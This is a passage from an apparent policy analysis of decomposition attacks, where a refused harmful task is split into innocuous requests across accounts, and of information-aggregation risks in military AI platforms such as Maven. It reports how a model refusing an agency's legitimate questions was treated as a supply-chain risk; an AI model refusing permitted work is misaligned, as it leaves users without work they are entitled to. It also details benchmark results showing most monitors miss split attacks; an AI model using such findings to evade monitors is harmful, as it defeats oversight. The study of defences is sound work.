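The theorem describes an ideal service. To see how practical monitors compare with it, Sun and colleagues screened 491 synthetic cyber-programming tasks, which they ran only in a closed test environment. They kept a task if it met four conditions:

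- Two commercial models refused the whole task.
- The attacker's own, weaker model couldn't complete it alone.
- A protected service answered each part when the part arrived by itself.
- The assembled answers passed the tests for the whole task.

This left 262 tasks. The main set contains the 91 for which the researchers had at least ten legitimate requests for every function. Those 91 tasks need 365 functions in total, and the 11,393 legitimate requests are for the same functions in ordinary contexts. The researchers counted a legitimate request as matched only if its answer passed the same test as the answer to the attack request.

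They then kept the text and order of the requests fixed and rotated which answer went to the attacker. This prevented a policy from succeeding merely by recognising the style of the attack requests. It also built the theorem's most important assumption into the test, so it is unsurprising that the policies struggled to tell attack requests from matched ones. The experiment is more informative about how much practical monitors lose beyond what the theorem already implies.

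A usable policy could refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests, which came mainly from real chatbot conversations. The researchers set each policy's threshold on separate tasks, then tested the policies on 21 tasks from the main set and 23 from families that no defence had encountered. All ten policies stayed within the 0.5% cap, so the table gives only attack success and the share of matched requests refused.

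| Policy | Attack success, main set | Matched requests refused, main set | Attack success, new families | Matched requests refused, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-based classifier | 94.61% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.01% | 0.32% |
| Adapted from *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
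| Running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 2.54% | 64.73% |
| Model that compares requests with forbidden tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 48.60% | 19.04% |
| Ledger of neutral descriptions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known functions | 93.88% | 1.42% | 83.47% | 4.56% |
| Exact record for all users together | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

Every policy either missed nearly all the attacks or refused too many matched requests. On the main set, the best result within both caps was 97.64%, little better than no defence. The running summary is the adapted DecomposedHarm monitor described earlier, which had a high refusal rate on new families.

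Badly placed thresholds explain only part of this. The researchers used the results on the new families to choose the best threshold for each of seven policies, which a real operator couldn't do. At a 1% cap, the lowest attack success was still 96.29%. Stopping every attack with any of these policies required refusing at least 65.40% of the matched requests.

The researchers also divided each policy's refusal rate for attack requests by its refusal rate for matched requests. A policy that distinguished attack requests from matched ones would score well above 1. Over 1,381 threshold settings on the new families, the median ratio was 1.028, so at a typical setting a policy refused attack requests only 2.8% more often than matched requests.

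The defences did better in a separate set of runs that allowed only one attempt at each piece. In the runs where they met the caps, the word-based classifier held average attack success to 8.75% and the function matcher held it to zero. The benchmark can therefore register a successful defence, but repeated attempts weaken this protection.

The researchers adapted several of the original systems to use only requests and account data, although some were designed to read replies or tool activity as well, so the comparison doesn't rank the originals. Four of the policies used the same small language model as a judge, and a stronger judge would probably recognise more functions. However, the policy in the last row of the table recognises every function perfectly and still broke the cap.

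### TwinGate's more hopeful result

Four months earlier, *TwinGate* had reported good detection in "untraceable" traffic, where the service has only the text of each request and no reliable information about users. Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, who were first and last author on the later paper, also worked on *TwinGate*.

TwinGate makes two embeddings of each request. The first represents the literal meaning of the text. A model that the researchers trained on thousands of divided harmful goals produces the second, which should be similar for requests that serve the same goal even if their subjects look unrelated. When a request arrives, the system takes up to three steps:

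1. It compares the literal meaning with every stored request. If it finds a near-copy, it repeats the earlier verdict.
2. If there is no near-copy, it compares the apparent goal with those of stored requests, and refuses the new request if one of them is close enough.
3. It stores the new request and the verdict for later comparisons.

Without the first step, the second might mistake the same common question from two ordinary users for parts of one attack. The system needs only two small models, and in the researchers' tests it handled more than 1,700 requests a second.

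TwinGate caught over 76% of the divided harmful goals, meaning it refused at least one part of each, while refusing fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Simulated live attacks succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and at most 18% of the time with TwinGate, even when the attacker knew how the system worked. In one test, the first refusal came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then.

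TwinGate and the later study used different kinds of legitimate requests, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the later results. TwinGate took its harmless requests from general collections of instructions and conversations, after removing any that a safety classifier flagged, and its harmful goals from safety benchmarks. A system can separate these two groups partly by learning which subjects belong to harmful goals, without having to distinguish an attacker from someone who legitimately wants the same answer. Every matched request in the later study tests that distinction.

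The two studies also calculate their false-block rates from different totals. As with the blocking sets discussed earlier, refusing rare pieces hardly raises a false-block rate measured over all legitimate traffic. Sun and colleagues report this rate for the exact record kept for all users together. In a stream where matched requests were 0.061% of legitimate traffic, the record stopped every attack and refused only 0.0155% of all legitimate requests, but a quarter of the matched ones.

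Whether an operator can reasonably restrict a piece of the capability depends on who else needs it. If a function is useful mainly for guiding missiles but a few researchers also need it, the operator might reasonably turn those researchers away or ask them to apply for access. It couldn't reasonably do the same to supply officers who ask about a port.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, similar to TwinGate, that finds earlier requests with the same hidden goal and passes them to a safety classifier. Its harmless example is a robotics project whose owner asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The tool's small model was better at finding such related requests than much larger general-purpose models. But correctly connecting the three questions still doesn't show whether they came from one hobbyist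 or three students.

TwinGate did poorly in the later comparison partly because of how it was adapted. The adapted version cut each request off after 64 tokens (words or parts of words), although a typical attack request had about 1,300 and a typical matched request about 1,760. After the researchers fixed this and two other faults, the system could distinguish requests for the functions from unrelated traffic reasonably well (AUC 0.78), but it was no better than guessing at distinguishing attack requests from matched ones (AUC 0.496). The repaired system still blocked nothing within the two caps.

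### What breaks the limit

The limit holds for a service that has only its own record of requests. Sun and colleagues compared three monitors that all recognise every function perfectly and differ only in whose answers they count together:

| The monitor keeps one record for | Attack success | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each group of requests that the service can link | 100% | 0% |
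| All users together | 0% | 22.34% |
| Each party that actually combines answers | 0% | 0% |

The first monitor fails because every attack request comes from a new group, so no single record accumulates enough requests to reveal the attack. The second treats unrelated users as if they were working together. The third works perfectly because the researchers gave it information about who receives each answer, which a real service doesn't have. Better recognition can't close the performance gap between the first and third monitors. The researchers name several measures that could narrow it, but they didn't test them.

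Reliable identity is the most direct of these. If each person can have only one account, the service can keep one record per person, and a person can no longer split the pieces among several accounts. A privacy-preserving credential could in principle prove that someone holds only one account without revealing who they are. Identity checks still exclude some legitimate users, and they don't detect when two people share answers. They are much easier to justify for military users, who already log in under their own names, than for everyone who uses a public chatbot.

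A service may also infer that different requests belong together. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the Russian drone team, so real groups are sometimes easier to link than the theorem assumes. Brown and colleagues found during a two-month test of their monitor that people reused variations of the same attack under different user names, and the resemblance helped the monitor catch them. They caution that this works only when the requests leave enough related traces.

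*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) uses features of writing style to link attack sessions. It recommends using the matches to rank cases for review, not to block requests. The method assumes that all traffic passes through one organisation's system. Comparing different customers would require a way to protect their records. Writing style can reveal personal or team habits, so an operator who collects it to find a few attackers also acquires sensitive information about everyone else.

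Another option is to make it harder to obtain many new accounts, by requiring payment, a waiting period or a reputation that takes time to earn. The service would still not know who is behind each account. Suppose each account costs $50 and a project needs six. The $300 might discourage a curious amateur, but it would hardly matter to a state weapons programme. Every honest new user would also have to pay $50, which a student may find harder to afford than the weapons programme would.

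Evidence for a user's stated purpose has to come from outside the conversation, because a user can write any purpose into a request and a model that assesses the explanation is only analysing the same text. A shipping order in the headquarters' logistics system is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the officer tells the assistant. It shows that someone has assigned work at the port, although it can't show that the officer will use the answers only for that work.

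Such evidence can help even if it is incomplete. Suppose it clears nine out of ten legitimate requests for every piece in the benchmark, and the attacker can't obtain it. The service can answer the cleared requests safely, so full protection would now mean refusing about 200 legitimate requests, down from 1,998. With the same allowance of 114 refusals, the lowest achievable attack success falls from 94.3% to

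1 − 114/200 = 43%.

The remaining refusals would all affect legitimate users who couldn't provide the evidence. The improvement would be smaller if attackers could obtain or forge that evidence.

An operator can also control what users do with the answers. It might run generated code only in a restricted environment, limit which tools the code can use, or release certain results only to an approved recipient. The operator then doesn't have to guess whether someone will combine two answers, because it controls or observes the system where they would do so. This is practical when the answers stay in an organisation's own system, but the operator of a public service usually loses control as soon as a user copies the text.

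## Aggregation inside an armed force's own systems

An armed force issues its own user accounts, and much of its work stays on networks it controls. The US military does a growing share of that work on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

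Many of these people have nothing to do with targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the Marine Corps is using a wider licence, which took effect on 1 October, to give more of its people accounts.

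Press reports describe the use of a language model in targeting during the Iran war. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* draws on the Washington Post and the Guardian. According to the Post, Maven, which then included Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that the system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder names no official who confirmed these details and doesn't distinguish what Claude did from what the rest of Maven did.

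Official statements are less specific. The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but Stanley was talking about the whole platform.

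### What can be out of bounds when targeting is allowed

Targeting is an authorised use of Maven, so a check that refused every target package would defeat the system's purpose, and even a monitor that recognised target packages perfectly would mostly flag authorised work. The boundary of permitted use has to depend on who makes the package, what information and model they use, and what happens to the package next.

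Several restrictions can apply to a file on a single bridge. A budget analyst with an account on the same platform as a targeting officer may lack the role to compile it, the targeting officer may lack the clearance for one of its sources, and the model's supplier may forbid an attack that no human has approved. The file may also be acceptable as a draft but not as the basis for a strike until reviewers have examined it.

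### The dispute over supplier terms

A disagreement about supplier terms has changed which models Maven uses. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Hours before the bombing of Iran began, the Trump administration announced that it would ban Anthropic from government systems, but it gave the department six months to phase out the company's models. The Decoder reports that the military used Claude in the war in the meantime.

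In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let it keep the company's products out of military contracts. A California judge struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns risks from an "adversary", while the second covers interference by "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent under the second.

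Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence in the appeals case included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives, and the court found this reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The ruling still shows that a military customer may take false blocks more seriously than a student using a public chatbot would. The department treats them as a security risk and will probably resist any check that refuses much legitimate work.

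On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

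Without waiting for the courts, the department had by May made agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to the Associated Press's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him on how Maven's users liked two of the replacements, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

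In the same interview, Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This is much broader than the two exclusions Anthropic had insisted on. CBS News had described a third version, which allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence if humans made the decisions on targets. An officer trying to stay within Anthropic's terms would rule out different uses under each version.

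The replacement models come with looser written terms. OpenAI's *our agreement with the department of war* allows all lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft from the department and that OpenAI rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew that statement. Even on OpenAI's account, the department wanted a model that seldom refuses. If it gets one, the limits on role, clearance and stage of approval will have to come mainly from the department's own rules.

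### A planner with a narrow tool

Some of Maven's newer tools, on their own, have nothing to do with targeting. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built about 33 apps in Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran campaign, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One summarised diplomatic cables about access to bases and airspace. Others predicted demand from munitions consumption data or filled gaps in fuel data. The account comes from one official's interview with one outlet, and nobody has independently verified the number of apps.

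A planner who may use only tools like these can't ask for a recommended strike plan, but may be able to reach one by elimination. For example, an operation might start from any of four bases with any of three types of munition, which gives 12 combinations. The cables rule out two bases, the fuel data rules out a third, and the stock figures rule out two types of munition, leaving one combination. The planner now has a single option to put forward, and no tool has broken a rule against recommendations.

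That option remains only because the force can supply it. Nobody has considered whether the operation is wise or lawful, and a commander who receives it as "the feasible option" may not realise that the planner's tools covered only supply. The planner may have done nothing improper, since working out what resources an operation can draw on is ordinary logistics work.

The overlap with targeting is hard to avoid. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Maven's weapon recommendations were based partly on stock levels and past performance against similar targets. The same stock figure can help a supply officer order replacements and a targeting officer choose a weapon. Withholding it from the supply officer would make the supply tool much less useful.

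### Several people and one document

Colleagues can combine permitted answers in a shared document without anyone setting out to collect them. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent had told staff not to bring in any product that they hadn't run through AI at least once. In an office with that rule, an analyst, an engineer and a transport officer might each ask a model for a paragraph and paste it into the same briefing. Each has the role and clearance for their own paragraph, but the briefing may go to people who have neither the role nor the clearance for some of the others.

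Linked data makes aggregation continuous. The Vanguard USA reports that Transportation Command's feeds reach the dashboard of the commander of U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, through shared links instead of slides and emails. This helps a reviewer, because a link still leads back to its source, whereas a pasted paragraph may not.

A linked page can change after someone has approved it. A security officer might check a page that combines a list of cargoes with ship positions from the previous month, and find nothing sensitive. If the owner of the position feed later starts updating it every hour, the page reveals where each cargo is now, even though no user has made a new request and nobody has edited the page. An official could classify the new combination as a compilation, but only after somebody notices it.

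### A model with wider access than its user

A model can also join facts before any user sees them. When a system retrieves documents to answer a question, it can check each one against the user's permissions and pass on only those the user may open. This check controls access to single documents but not to combinations. A user with access to 40 documents has access to 780 pairs, and some pairs may reveal a relationship above the user's clearance, as the three tables did in the example of XYZ. Without a model, the user might never have read the two documents side by side.

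In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a secure data centre and the department would remain the only owner of the data. The article names no official who confirmed the plan. In September, at the conference Harper covered, Mazol said that the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and he asked for money for government-owned ones. His remarks fit the reported plan but don't show that any such training had begun.

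Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that if the whole department used the same model, it could give people information they weren't cleared to see. Training doesn't store each document as a separate file with its own permissions, so there may be no permissions to check when a user asks a question. A reviewer may also be unable to tell which record an answer came from, or whether it came from several.

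A separate model for each level of clearance would reduce this risk, but two officers with the same clearance can still have a different need to know. An officer planning a relief flight and an officer planning a raid may both hold Top Secret clearances without being entitled to see each other's plans. If a model was trained on both sets of plans, its answer to the first officer's question about free landing slots could reveal the timing of the raid.

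The Pentagon also wants AI to help with classification, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a pilot it launched in October. If the program marked documents one at a time, it would miss relationships between them, just as a per-request check misses relationships between requests. Comparing all the documents might reveal those relationships, but the program would then need the same wide access that makes the trained models risky.

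### Named users and lost trails

An armed force can link queries to the same person much more easily than a public service can, because an officer who wanted ten named accounts would have to deceive the people who issue them. The department also knows each person's unit and current task, so it can often guess who will combine answers with whom. Its monitoring is therefore closer to the ideal monitor that Sun and colleagues tested, which kept one record for each party that combines answers.

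The move to a single platform helps with this as well. Requests that staff once made in several systems are now recorded in one, although the change also gives a single account access to more of the pieces. Maven's size limits how the department can use these records. It has about as many users as the invented public service in the base-rate example, so a daily check of every history could likewise produce far more false alerts than real ones.

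Each trace also covers only one network. Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* explains that the military typically uses unclassified networks for administration and can use classified ones for mission planning and weapons targeting. An officer could ask about weather and shipping on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI service, and write the plan on a classified terminal. One log would then contain the questions and the other the plan. The officer's name would appear in both, but somebody would have to combine the logs, and the combined log would need at least as much protection as the classified one.

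Using several suppliers can further divide the record of what an officer has asked. OpenAI runs its own safety system for its models in the department's cloud, including classifiers that it updates, and expects this to let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Those classifiers would have no record of what the same officer asked Grok. Michael wanted several models because he thought the department had been wrong to rely on just one. That makes sense for keeping up with the technology, but it leaves each supplier with a smaller part of any officer's history.

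Answers from a model also become harder to trace once staff share them. A log can show who asked for a paragraph, but it doesn't usually show who later read it in a briefing or repeated it in a meeting. Work done by phone, on a whiteboard or on paper leaves no log entry.

Some may use their own computers. Another anonymous official told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and could do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether any of this was government work, but a difference that large gives people a reason to do some government work at home. The supplier would then see a private customer with no visible connection to a headquarters.

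### What approval catches

Officers must submit a target package for approval before using it for an official strike. The reviewers see the finished file and can question whoever proposed it, whether the pieces came from one session or forty, or from accounts that nobody linked.

Vetting can expose a wrong location or a fact that a model invented, and validation can expose a target that doesn't serve the commander's objectives. A lawyer can advise on whether the site is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The commander then decides whether to strike, knowing about other operations that the file's author may not have known about.

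A file can pass all of these steps even though nobody knows how it was put together. Reviewers may then count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim about a site is as likely to be true as false, and that a report is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The report raises the probability of the claim to 4/5, or 80%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to 16/17, or 94%. But if what looks like a second report is only a model's rewording of the first, made at another officer's request, the probability is still 80%. The reviewer can't tell which figure applies without knowing where both reports came from.

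Reviewers may also miss what a model left out. If an intelligence report includes a doubt about who uses a building and the model's summary omits it, the file will make the building's use seem more certain than the report does. A reviewer can find the doubt by opening the original report, but only if the file identifies that report.

Approval comes too late to protect secrets, because by the time reviewers reject a file for combining too much, its authors have already read it, and perhaps so has everyone with access to the shared document. A lawyer who applies the law of war also has no particular reason to check the supplier's contract. And a product that nobody calls a target package may never reach these reviewers. For example, the planner's single feasible option would arrive as a logistics estimate, and the linked page would stay on a dashboard.

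Speed makes tracing harder. The 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 342 a day, and The Decoder reports that the military struck roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The assumptions in the table are that a reviewer works 12 hours a day, takes 30 minutes to assess a file of 20 pieces, and needs another five minutes to trace each piece to its source.

| Files per day | Reviewers needed to assess the files | Reviewers needed to trace every piece as well |
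|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over the 38 days) | 15 | 62 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 42 | 181 |

The times are invented, and staff may have prepared and reviewed many of the targets long before the war, so the table doesn't estimate the real workload. But tracing the sources takes more than four times as many people in this example, so a headquarters in a hurry would be tempted to assess only the file.

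An armed force could also be tempted to automate part of the review. If Maven assessed the legal grounds for strikes, as the Guardian reported, the same platform helped to build the case for a target and to judge that case. An error in the underlying data could then affect both steps, and the legal assessment would seem to confirm the case without independently checking it. David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London, warned in the Guardian of "cognitive off-loading", in which people deciding on a strike feel detached from its consequences because a machine has done the thinking.

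Smaller staffs could make it easier or harder to notice when pieces of a file don't belong together. According to a Georgetown University study cited by The Decoder, an artillery unit in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do the work of 2,000 staff with about 20 people. Each of the 20 handles far more of a file than anyone did before, and so may be better placed to notice two pieces that don't belong together. But if that person misses the problem, far fewer colleagues remain who might catch it.

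## Controls where the pieces are put together

Reviewers could trace a file's sources much faster if the assistant recorded them as it wrote each answer. The record is about the file, so nobody has to decide whether any single request was suspicious. An organisation can also check finished products, grant access only for approved tasks, give less detail in a few sensitive answers, and review samples of past work.

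### Labels that follow an answer

Access control determines who may open a document. It restricts the release of information but not its later spread, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. Information-flow control controls that spread by labeling each item and passing the label on to everything made from it. When an assistant combines sources, the system works out a label for the result and delivers the result only if the recipient's permissions allow that label.

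*APPA* (2026), a design for AI agents, labels each item with the people who may read it and a level of trust. When items are combined, only people who may read every source may read the result, which takes the lowest trust level among the sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a fuel record, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a berth record, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same rule to a model's summaries, so rewording a record doesn't remove its restrictions.

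This inheritance does not restrict who can read the four answers about the port once they are combined. Every supply officer may read each answer, and therefore the combination. Controlling aggregation requires giving the combination a stricter label than any of its parts.

Foley (1990), in *Lattices for Security Policies*, a report for a British defence laboratory, shows how to build such a control. In the report's example, a database holds the latitudes and longitudes of missiles, and an operator may see either but not both. Foley gives the two kinds of data separate labels and places a third label, "coordinate", above them. A file of latitudes and a file of longitudes together have the label "coordinate", which the operator may not receive. The system therefore has to judge everything the operator receives as a group.

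Somebody has to define "coordinate" before the system can enforce it. The system can use labels to apply a decision about which combinations are sensitive, but not to discover a combination that nobody considered.

### Keeping the label across sessions and files

A label is of little use against slow collection if it disappears when the session ends. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that stores each result with its label and a short description, then restores the original label when a later request uses the result. Summaries inherit the labels of their sources, so if an officer reused last month's restricted berth summary in a new briefing, the briefing would be restricted too.

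*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also keeps a signed record of the earlier entries each new entry came from. The signature alone isn't enough, because it proves only who wrote an entry. If an agent summarises a hostile web page, the summary has the agent's genuine signature. One test used six pairs of banking tasks and was set up so that the agent was easy to mislead. The attack succeeded on all six pairs when the system checked only signatures, and on none when it also traced the sources.

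Tracing becomes less reliable as people summarise summaries. One version of the system uses a second model to estimate how strongly each entry depends on earlier ones, and ignores links below a threshold. Ouyang and Hou examined what would happen if those estimates weakened with each step, starting at 0.9 and losing 30% each time:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the system would track the source through four successive summaries but not a fifth. A paragraph could easily be reworded five times between an analyst's first question and a commander's briefing. A lower threshold would let the system track the source further, but would also restrict more entries that hardly depend on the source.

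An organisation can also work out which sources an agent used after it has acted. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditor that reads an agent's logs and connects stored material with its later use. In one of their examples, an agent saves a confidential forecast on day 1 and rewords it in a report on day 4. The auditor looks for similar meaning, and if it finds none, it tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source. It scored an F1 of 0.928 on 400 scenarios that the researchers built themselves, compared with 0.522 for an earlier label-based system. A person still has to decide whether each connection it finds is harmful, and by then the agent has already produced the output.

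These three systems guard against outsiders who plant hostile content for an agent to read. Girrens and Wang explicitly trust the user's request. Nobody has shown that the systems detect a user who combines permitted answers, but they do keep the records that someone investigating such a user would want.

### When everything becomes restricted

If labels can only become stricter, more and more material becomes restricted. Sabelfeld and Myers called this "label creep" and thought it made systems too restrictive for general use when they assign labels while a program is running.

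Language models make over-restriction worse because it's hard to tell which parts of a session influenced an answer. The basic method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each answer the labels of everything in the model's context. After one question about a restricted fuel figure, every later answer in the session would be restricted, even a weather forecast. If 5% of questions use a restricted source, 64% of sessions will be restricted by the twentieth question.

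Label checks can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. When Girrens and Wang turned on their checks, the share of tasks their agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0% overall, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on tasks that ran over several requests. Most of the drop came from rules against acting on untrusted data, so a system that tracked only secrecy might see a smaller one.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better arrangement of agents would help. The study simulated tasks in which several agents made 20 tool calls, some of them sensitive, and measured the share of calls that carried the stricter label. The share was lower when agents had more direct links to one another, because information didn't have to pass through agents that had no use for it. It was also lower when there were more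 agents, and when the sensitive tools were given to a few dedicated agents.

But more links need more monitoring. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. Even the ideal arrangement lost some usefulness, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that a system also needs a safe way to relax labels. They didn't run a language model, and their results show which arrangements do better but don't predict how much usefulness a real headquarters would lose.

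*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions that a label can be relaxed by finding the messages that influenced an answer and generating the answer again from those alone. The weather forecast would then lose the fuel figure's label. An official can also relax a label by approving a release. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an approval that works once and applies only to a particular sender, destination, content and version of the sources. Such an approval would no longer apply to the dashboard page whose ship positions changed from monthly to hourly after a security officer had checked it, because the new positions would be a different version.

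An official who approves releases one at a time can still release every piece needed for a prohibited military capability. The approval form therefore needs to list what the same recipient has already received.

### Checking the finished product

A product check examines a file when someone tries to export it or load it into a weapon or command system. The checker looks at the file, and its source record if there is one, to decide whether the pieces in it add up to something prohibited, then releases, refuses or quarantines it. Unlike command approval, which concerns whether a strike should go ahead, the check also covers files that nobody has submitted as a target package, such as a logistics estimate.

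Armed forces could add the check to controls they already have on data transfers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) call for staff to validate digital signatures and search all text for keywords when manually exporting data from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. Anything that fails a security check stays in quarantine until someone reviews it. The 2024 edition also recommended that a trusted person review and authorise such exports beforehand. SPARTA, a reference on threats to space systems, lists *AC-4(9)*, a US security control that requires human review of whichever information flows an organisation specifies.

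A keyword search would probably pass the port briefing, because the briefing needn't contain the word "target" or any secret marking. A useful check has to look for combinations, such as a time and a weakness for the same site. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a language model to compare a proposed output with protected records, because pattern matching misses rewording and similarity scores work badly on short texts. The model returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", since an explanation could reveal what the records contain. An officer whose briefing is blocked would therefore have to ask a cleared reviewer what to remove.

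For a weapon or command system, a wrong release matters more than a delay. *SafeFlow* (2026) holds consequential actions until they meet every release condition, and a model's explanation can point to evidence but can't authorise the release. Similarly, a command system could accept a file only if a reviewer had digitally signed that exact version. Any later edit would invalidate the signature.

The gate has the same weakness as a per-request check if it checks each export separately. A user could export the paragraph on roads on Monday and the shipping schedule on Thursday, then combine them at the destination. To prevent this, the gate needs a record of earlier exports to the same destination. *APPA* already lets a tool call depend on the agent's earlier actions, and an organisation could write a similar rule for exports.

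Software is harder to check by reading than documents are, because a reviewer may have to run the assembled program to find out what it does. Even for documents, a person would need ten hours to review 40 exports a day at 15 minutes each. Like command approval, export review also comes too late to keep the file from people who have already read it.

### Tying access to an approved task

Suppose a supervisor approves the task "move 40 containers through the port between 3 and 7 March". The assistant compares each question with that task. It answers questions about the port's roads and cranes on those dates, and refuses or refers questions about another port or about June.

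*SPA* describes a technical version of this idea. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the program that carries out the plan can't add, remove or reorder steps. The agent therefore can't use what the tools return to widen its task. The headquarters could likewise fix an officer's task before the officer sees any answers.

If 6 of the 200 officers have orders for the port, task-based access prevents the other 194 from using the assistant to collect the four answers. The six can still get all four because their task requires them, so the control doesn't stop an insider among them.

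Someone other than the user has to approve the task, which should preferably match an existing record such as a shipping order. Even then, a supervisor in a hurry may approve a task as broad as "support operations in the region", which would permit almost any question. Two officers with different tasks can also each obtain half of a completion set and share their halves. The organisation can look for overly broad tasks by counting how many kinds of sensitive answer each one permits.

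If each of the 200 officers needs three approvals a week and each approval takes four minutes, the supervisors spend a total of 40 hours a week on them, about one full-time job. Urgent work would need an override with a review afterwards. A public service has no supervisors to approve its users' tasks, so it can't use this control in the same form.

### Giving less detail in a few answers

An assistant can sometimes answer a sensitive question usefully without giving the detail that completes the prohibited capability. In the convoy example, the answer about the gate revealed the exact hour at which heavy vehicles could leave. The assistant could instead have given a six-hour window, or said only that they could leave that day. The first two answers in the example would still have reduced the 504 possibilities to 24.

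| Answer about the gate | Possible departures left | Bits removed by all three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hour | 1 | 8.98 |
| Six-hour window | 6 | 6.39 |
| Day only | 24 | 4.39 |

Only the last version stays within the 5-bit limit used earlier, but a planner booking a crane for the whole day may not need anything more precise. Drivers do need the exact hour, but the assistant could withhold it until the morning of departure and then send it only to drivers with an order. An observer who obtained it that morning would have little time to use it.

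Like a blocking set, this control hinders legitimate users least when few of them need the exact answer. The assistant can apply it without a record of earlier requests.

The windows have to be fixed in advance. If one answer gives 06:00 to 12:00 and another gives 11:00 to 17:00, a user can compare them and work out that the time is between 11:00 and 12:00. The rule also has to cover every gate, because being vague about only one would show that it matters. *SPA* replaces items the user isn't allowed to see with a visible marker and delivers the rest, which preserves more of the answer but can also draw attention to the gap.

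Giving less detail doesn't help if the user can find the exact hour on a public notice or by calling the gate. It also rarely works for software, because a deliberately inaccurate routine may be useless to legitimate users. The assistant would have to either give the routine or withhold it.

### Reviewing samples afterwards

A reviewer can later read some users' histories and the documents those users produced, and decide whether the answers added up to something prohibited. The review can lead to an investigation, a correction to the list of completion sets, or no action.

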